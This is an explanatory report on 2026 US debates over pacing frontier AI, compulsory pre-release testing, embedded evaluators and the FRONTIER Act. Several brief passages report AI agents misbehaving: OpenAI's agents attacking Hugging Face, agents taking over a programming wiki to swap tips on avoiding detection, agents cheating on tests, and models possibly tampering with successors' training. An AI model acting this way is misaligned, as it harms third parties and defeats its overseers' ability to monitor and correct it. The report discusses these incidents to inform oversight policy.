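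The project's latest advice is close to that of people who want a halt. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Developers would negotiate its terms, and independent third parties would verify compliance. The legislators also want new laws, but they want to start with the companies because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. However, competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products,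 and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. A purely private agreement might therefore be the quickest to write but hard to carry out legally.

### "They could just stop"

David Sacks, who opposes new rules, tells worried companies to slow themselves down. Another opponent, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, wrote of the petition, "It is their company. They could just stop." The criticism has some merit, because several signatories decide how fast their companies move.

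Supporters of pacing reply that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious competitors and leaves the overall race almost unchanged. Anthropic's delays show that one company can act alone, but Anthropic has been willing to do little without the others. It has adopted a wait of only 14 days, although it proposes that the law require at least 60.

Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. But he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse.

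The November principles address part of Karpf's objection, since they would let the government overrule Anthropic as well as its rivals. They would also exempt companies far from the frontier. But a slowdown could still benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins, and a company about to catch up would have good reason to see it as unfair.

### Is slower safe enough?

People who want a halt think pacing would only postpone the disaster. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In response to the September essay, he wrote that slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 would not be enough. The 14-day wait made him think 85 was a fairer figure than 50. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would add only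 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

Amodei replies that the danger depends on how carefully people train, test and monitor AI, and that the right choices could make the risk "very small". He still opposes a halt, for much the same reasons as in his January essay, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The disagreement is largely about how much safety research could achieve in a year or two. Amodei's case is strongest for problems that are already observable, such as agents cheating on tests, because researchers can try a remedy and see whether it works. It is weaker for superintelligence, which nobody can yet study directly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, has written that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios. Lifland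 thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", yet he supports building the means to slow down. Someone who wants a halt can consistently support this too, because slowing development and a treaty to stop training would both require inspectors who could see what companies were doing and governments that could order them to stop.

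## The case for compulsory testing before release

Compulsory testing is a smaller demand than a slowdown. A developer could build as strong a model as it liked, at any speed, but outsiders would have to check the model for certain dangers before release, and under some proposals the government could keep it off the market. The argument is that a company racing its competitors shouldn't be the only judge of whether its product is safe. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital pays for the damage even if it never bought anything from the developer.

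Testing also appeals to people who disagree about other things. Anthropic wants tests to determine how dangerous open-weight models are, and Nvidia, which opposes blanket restrictions on them, has also called for rigorous evaluation. But "testing" can mean anything from a published report to a government veto. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed proposals eight days apart in June 2026, and the two differ on almost every point.

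### The June proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he did not ask for compulsory testing sooner. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos has since put the danger of cyberattacks beyond doubt, and he expects biological risks to follow soon. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing.

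Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed giving the main job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The most capable frontier models, with no threshold given |
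| Tester | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed, or a government agency | CAISI, plus certified private assessors for periodic checks |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement |
| Timing of outside tests | At regular intervals | Before public release |
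| What counts as failing | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | No pass mark |
| What the government can do | Options include fines, bans on further releases and limits on released models | Recommend changes |

The FAA must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Neither scheme works quite this way. Anthropic's framework would let the government act against a dangerous model, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator to finish before each release. OpenAI's evaluation would come before release, but the government couldn't use the result to block the release.

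Amodei also takes a firmer position in the essay than his company does in the framework, which presents the power to block as a set of options and says governments could start with something less strict. His November principles are closer to the aviation model because they would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use.

### Which models, and who pays

Critics of compulsory testing often say that the cost would fall hardest on small companies and developers of open models. In response, OpenAI proposes limiting the rule to the most capable systems. Anthropic would also apply the financial thresholds, so a university or startup would be exempt even if it trained a very large model.

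In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) doubts that a narrow rule is enough. She compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. How much this matters depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither. Anthropic suggests that governments or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, mainly to keep them independent. A fund financed by the largest developers could also spare a newcomer much of the cost.

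Anthropic's thresholds largely resolve the objection about small companies, but they could exempt dangerous models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the 10²⁵ operations that would trigger the rule. Because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed, Anthropic suggests regulators may later need a threshold based on what models can do. Someone would then have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it, though a short first test could screen out most models.

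Open developers would still have fewer ways to fix a model that failed, but they would in practice be exempt from OpenAI's rule on reporting incidents. Khan points out that the rule depends on the developer being able to see how people use its model, which isn't possible once the weights are public.

### Who does the testing

Government testers already examine frontier models before release, but mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. American developers work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without permission once it is public.

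In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) said that the government was testing models' hacking abilities before it had finished the framework for doing so. Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, complained that the process was not yet consistent. The planned framework covered only cyber risks, which left out most of the dangers on both companies' lists.

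Both companies would let private organisations do some of the work. Anthropic's framework allows for a market of evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. This could draw on more expertise than one agency has, but a developer might choose whichever evaluator was most lenient. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Elon Musk's idea of having competitors review each other's models would also solve the shortage of expertise, though competitors have an interest in finding fault.

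Khan thinks the government should consider doing the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when a regulator has thousands of products to check, but only about five companies develop frontier models. Government staff would not depend on the companies for fees and could more easily use classified information about weapons. Hiring them would be difficult. A draft House bill implied a CAISI budget of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects expert salaries to strain that budget more than computing costs. Most of the people best qualified to test frontier models work for the companies that make them, so she also wants rules on conflicts of interest.

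Both companies want the tests to cover catastrophes. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The narrow focus makes testing more manageable, but it would offer little to people who want laws that address present harms.

### What testers see, and what counts as failing

A tester who can only chat with the finished product may learn more about its refusals than about its abilities. Testers often need a version with weaker safeguards to find out how much a model could help an attacker. Anthropic's framework allows for this and would require evaluators to protect such versions from theft. Evaluators would also be able to read the company's full risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review covering, among other things, whether the company was right to withhold parts of the report from the public.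 OpenAI wants CAISI to have classified computers and help from the security agencies, but says less about what a developer would have to hand over.

The pass mark is the least developed part of both schemes. Under Anthropic's scheme, a model fails if it poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" in one of the four areas even with its safeguards in place. Two competent evaluators could disagree about what is significant. OpenAI's has no pass mark because CAISI would only advise. Khan notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", and that nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

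She adds that whoever designs the tests effectively decides what is dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies, which know the models best. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their help but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have others check them. Otherwise, officials might enforce standards that the industry had largely written for itself.

### Who can stop a release

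Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that disagreed with CAISI could release its model anyway. It would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and it could be liable for severe harm. OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan takes the worry about a government censor seriously and thinks disclosure and liability would work for most problems, but suing a company after a biological attack can't reverse the harm.

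The law would also set CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would make the rule weakest when CAISI had the most work. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because without a deadline an underfunded agency could block a model by never finishing its tests. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would deal with both problems fairly well.

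Anthropic's framework includes several ways for governments to restrain a regulator that could block models. The agency might have to sue and let a court decide, with temporary orders available in emergencies. It might be allowed to act only on findings from the developer's assessment or an independent evaluator, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

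### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 12, two days after Anthropic published this framework and three days after it launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used a different power when it issued the export order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the order's restriction on foreign users applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

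Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and said an American official had confirmed that Commerce sent it. But the government had not published the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Much of what outsiders knew about the order therefore came from Anthropic, which said it cited national security.

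Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government, and that the same reasoning could stop every developer from releasing anything new. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and presented the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

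Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The models had been restricted for 18 days.

The government can therefore force a closed model off the market within days without a new testing law. But export controls are a poor substitute for one. They restrict access to a model by nationality, which has little to do with whether the model is safe. The government also published neither a test result nor a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a rule requiring equal treatment would have made officials either restrict OpenAI's model too or leave Fable 5 unrestricted.

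In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still said, consistent with its framework, that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The shutdown also weakens the argument for giving CAISI a purely advisory role. If a testing law left out a veto, officials could still block models through export controls, with fewer safeguards for the company.

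### Models used inside the company

Testing at release can miss the danger, as it would have with the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons to look earlier. While still in internal use, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Safety also depends on things that testing the finished model reveals little about, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to gain from the change, but the Hugging Face attack supports its main point.

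Outsiders can test internal models if companies cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to records of the models' reasoning.

The June proposals would make some of this compulsory. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than those on sale. OpenAI wants certified assessors to check internal models periodically. Such checks might reveal weak monitoring in advance, but they would probably miss an attack like July's, which developed over about five days. An independent observer would need to be present almost all the time to catch one.

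### Embedded evaluators

Besides verifying a slowdown, the embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan would report incidents and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

Embedded evaluators could also make it harder to hide an accident. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers uncovered an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on avoiding detection. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records and a duty to report might have disclosed the incident much sooner.

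In September Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's team had company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could still make the team remove some sensitive findings.

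Anthropic used that power heavily on METR's November report about the company's rate of progress. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.

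In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team the access it needs for a particular project, whereas an evaluator treated like an employee could follow up anything suspicious. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may grow.

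### Does testing lend false approval?

Some critics fear that testing will make dangerous development look responsible. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Amodei's comparison with banking is misleading. A bank supervisor works for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants might disqualify METR.

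The objection describes the current arrangements well. However, METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, over part of the company's August risk report. An evaluator that publishes its disagreements gives critics better evidence, even if it can't force the company to act.

A compulsory scheme could also reduce the danger of false approval by leaving companies open to lawsuits even if they follow the rules, as Anthropic's framework would. OpenAI also opposes blanket legal protection. People who want a halt would still object, because the scheme would let companies keep building stronger models as long as they pass a test.

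Congress could give evaluators a legal right to stay, as Amodei proposed in November, but finding enough evaluators would be harder. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR is now also one of OpenAI's four assessors.

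## The case against restricting AI development

Opponents of new restrictions include two groups that agree on little else. Donald Trump, his adviser David Sacks and allied investors want the United States to build AI as fast as it can, and they think companies can manage safety themselves. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect society to adopt AI slowly, even if the models improve quickly. They would put more effort into helping society withstand the harms than into restricting the technology.

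### The case for speed

Basu sums up the administration's doctrine as build faster, regulate less and beat China. On September 13 Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." If that is right, a rule that delays American companies can do harm even if it makes each model a little safer. The administration takes a similar view of international rules. At a summit in India in February, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

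Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver from competition law or a federal approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argues that product liability and market pressure already give developers good reason to prevent accidents without government direction. If a model wrecks a customer's database, for example, the customer can sue and other buyers may leave.

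Liability has advantages over a permit. The cost to the company grows with the damage, and a court judges what happened instead of what a regulator feared might happen. Constantin notes that European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9. Injured people will have to show that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. However, Europe isn't a precedent for relying on liability alone, because its AI Act also regulates developers directly. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

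House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote on AI "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that lawmakers don't yet understand. He would rather begin with a summit of political leaders and the heads of the main developers. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), however, argues that the law can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Congress could require such checks without settling every technical question first.

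The administration hasn't always followed its own doctrine. In June it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market even though no testing law was in place. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a developer's main product with little warning. Someone who cares mostly about developing AI quickly might therefore prefer a clear law to no law.

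### Who would gain from new rules

Sacks also distrusts the alarm about AI. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He and several investors suspect that the leading companies are encouraging the panic to obtain favourable rules. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry that can't get rid of a regulator gains control of it.

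The fullest version of the charge is The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. He says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it at his request, but that doesn't make the claims more reliable. Together, Erickson and Sacks object to five measures.

| Measure | Who would gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside audits | Large developers | An audit costs about the same for any company, so it takes a larger share of a startup's budget |
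| Federal approval of models above a certain size | Developers that can already meet the requirements | Newcomers would struggle to get approval |
| A waiver letting companies agree on a pace | The companies in the lead | They could stop racing each other without fear of being overtaken |
| Approval that replaces product liability | Companies whose models could do the most damage | They would pay a fixed cost instead of damages that grow with the harm |
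| METR and similar groups as evaluators | Anthropic | Donors who invested in Anthropic also fund the non-profits that would supply the experts |

Erickson has a good historical example in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Among the current proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to that system, because it would require developers of advanced models to get a federal charter. But Bernie Sanders wants to ban what the leading companies are trying to build, so it is hard to see the bill as their work.

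The claim about audits fits the companies' own proposals less well. Under the financial thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, a startup would pay nothing until it was large, though the cost might still discourage it from growing past them. Erickson names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but he also puts Meta's profit last year at more than $60 billion, so it could easily afford an audit. A rule that made it harder to publish weights would hurt Meta more. The suspicion is more reasonable for that kind of rule, because open developers have fewer ways to fix a model that fails a test.

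Anthropic and OpenAI have not asked for approval to replace liability, and their June proposals would both leave developers open to lawsuits.

The cartel charge is more serious, because if the leading companies all slowed down together, they would save money and their customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei himself wrote that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated talks about pacing. Mediation would make a secret deal harder, but the companies would still have a stake in the outcome. But Sacks's alternative may also conflict with antitrust law, since he told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

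The companies' positions do not fit the theory either. If compulsory audits protected the leading companies, OpenAI should welcome them, yet Alex Bores accuses it of working against them in several states. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, which are much more profitable than Anthropic or OpenAI, oppose new rules. They also have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when development is fast.

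Anthropic is a harder case because it supports rules that would bind it, including a government power to block its models. That doesn't prove good faith, since a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait are better evidence because its competitors didn't share those sacrifices. The capture argument doesn't explain these steps well, though a sceptic could call them small sacrifices made to win support for the rules Anthropic wants.

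Some of the argument is about the people involved. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Erickson points out that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. These connections deserve disclosure, but they don't show that anyone staged the resignation. People who fear AI might well invest in a company they consider careful and also give money to campaigners. Erickson also says that Sanders introduced his bill within days of the post, but Sanders had announced it on September 3, before Coxon resigned.

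Even a complete account of who gains from restricting AI wouldn't show whether the danger is real, but it is a good reason to look closely at thresholds, who pays the evaluators and any waiver from competition law.

### The White House accord

The administration formalized its trust in self-restraint on September 29, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company some reports list as xAI and others as SpaceX.

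Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
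2. An internal team would check that these controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acted on them.

The design is sensible, though limited. The outside auditor would report to the board committee as well as to the staff whose work it checks, which would make it harder for managers to hide a bad result. The first commitment also covers training, so it could apply to accidents before release, like the July attack on Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

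But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", while The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Safety advocates told the paper that a moral obligation is not the same as an enforceable one. For the third commitment, the White House has at least set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors.

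Wheeler (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore ask a friendly auditor a narrow question and still claim to have kept its promise. Wheeler's objection also uses the capture argument against the administration. Sacks warned that dominant companies would shape the rules in their own favor, yet under the accord six large companies will meet to develop the standards by which outsiders judge them. Sacks welcomed the accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

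In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu also describes a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had people who could see the problem but no one who could make managers listen. The board committee might help, but only if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

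Supporters of binding rules can accept the companies' offers and still get something stronger. At a G7 meeting in June, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, adding government and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. Congress could do the same with the accord. Its four layers are already close to a draft law, and six of the companies such a law would cover have said they find them acceptable.

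### Trump's changing statements on guardrails

Trump's language changed a good deal during the autumn. On September 13 he rejected a slowdown but said the country could add guardrails (Ingham, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, 2026). The next day he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (full post in AP, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also dismisses (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

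Two weeks later he signed an accord that treats some of those risks as real. After the midterm elections he told *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable, that he would work with Democrats on safeguards and that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented this as a new openness. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

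Trump's tone therefore changed more than his policy. He had accepted guardrails in principle the day before he called the danger a hoax, and in November he still wouldn't accept strong ones. These statements don't make clear which bill he would sign.

### Slow adoption and the case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, oppose some restrictions, but not because they think the danger is a hoax or AI is overrated. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the models' capabilities will.

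The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and says many people instead imagine AI as a separate species. The newer article applies the idea to medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a clinical trial still takes years because of regulation and the need to check that a drug is safe.

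Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups for ignoring half of the problem. Many AI chief executives assume that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption, so these critics concentrate on slowing the development of models. The second group treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to keep AI from disrupting them. The researchers cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

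They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time" and do not oppose regulation in general, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They also doubt that society can rely on non-proliferation (keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands), because they expect such models to remain widely available. The release of GLM-5.3 so soon after Claude Mythos supports that expectation.

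They want to reform institutions rather than bypass or protect them. In medicine, that means asking how to make drug testing faster, what prevents researchers from doing more of it by computer simulation and how regulators should change. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For example, a hospital with secure offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used Claude, GLM-5.3 or no AI.

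The researchers take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding that models still lack judgement is consistent with this result. But the acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research considerably before it can do it alone.

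In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the newsletter writer oliviahelens replies that the 2025 essay is popular partly because people want it to be true, and that good governance and progress on alignment are urgent. The stronger objection is that slow adoption delays benefits more than harms. A new drug has to get through trials, doctors and insurers before it helps patients, but a criminal can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customers were using the more capable of the agents' two models. AI companies, where recursive self-improvement would happen, also adopt their own models quickly.

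Slow institutions can even be a reason to restrict development. If hospitals need five years to secure their systems and open models gain a dangerous new ability every few months, the hospitals will stay behind unless they move faster or the models improve more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues focus mostly on making institutions faster. That helps with models that are already public, but it would not help against the kind of superintelligence MIRI fears, because a society has to survive the first failure to recover from it.

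## What the law should contain

Almost everyone in this dispute wants some law. Even David Sacks, who rejects a federal approval process, relies on product liability, which courts enforce. People disagree about how strictly the law should constrain developers and which harms it should address.

Legal tools range from requiring a company to publish its safety plans to forbidding it to build a system. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines several of these tools. It would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. A developer's duties would grow with its revenue and spending on AI.

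### From disclosure to prohibition

Disclosure rules constrain developers least. The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deploys the model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework covering the dangers it tests for, how it protects its model weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally.

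The company would then be legally required to follow its own framework, rather than doing so voluntarily. The US attorney general, and any state attorneys general who opted in, could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic has supported disclosure laws for years. Critics object that a company can write an easy framework for itself. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements within 180 days.

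Incident reporting rules require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept some version of them, and the main difficulty is deciding which incidents companies must report. California's existing law, SB 53, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the only clause that might have required OpenAI to report the attack is a separate one on models that deceive their developer. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack, because it lists loss of control without mentioning injury, at least in the official summary. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

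The bill would require two kinds of independent audit. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether they followed their own frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were good enough. These organisations could see unredacted records at any time, and one that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

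The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, defends using private organisations on the grounds that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Sacks and Erick Erickson oppose compulsory audits because they expect such audits to favour large companies, though this bill exempts small ones.

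The verifiers would apply an odd standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expects AI to cure most cancers could pass a model with a considerable chance of causing disaster, even though a verifier who doubts the cures would fail it. Anthropic's June framework also left room for disagreement, but its test at least depended only on how large the danger was.

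Liability law lets injured people sue a company to make it pay for harm after it happens. The FRONTIER Act would leave general liability law in place. A Senate plan would go further and create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Lawmakers can also make people who use AI liable. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, which the Senate passed in January, that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or distribute the deepfakes.

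The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers instead of requiring companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding, in writing, that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

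These emergency powers would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the June export order against Fable 5. It might not prevent all such orders, because officials could cite another national security reason for using export controls.

Limits on development would apply before a company had anything to release. Amodei's November principles include one such limit, a waiting period, while Trump, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg reject a slowdown. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, doubts that the government has a clear legal way to order a slowdown across the industry. She expects restraints aimed at particular harms, along with stronger export controls and existing product liability, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*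 (2026).

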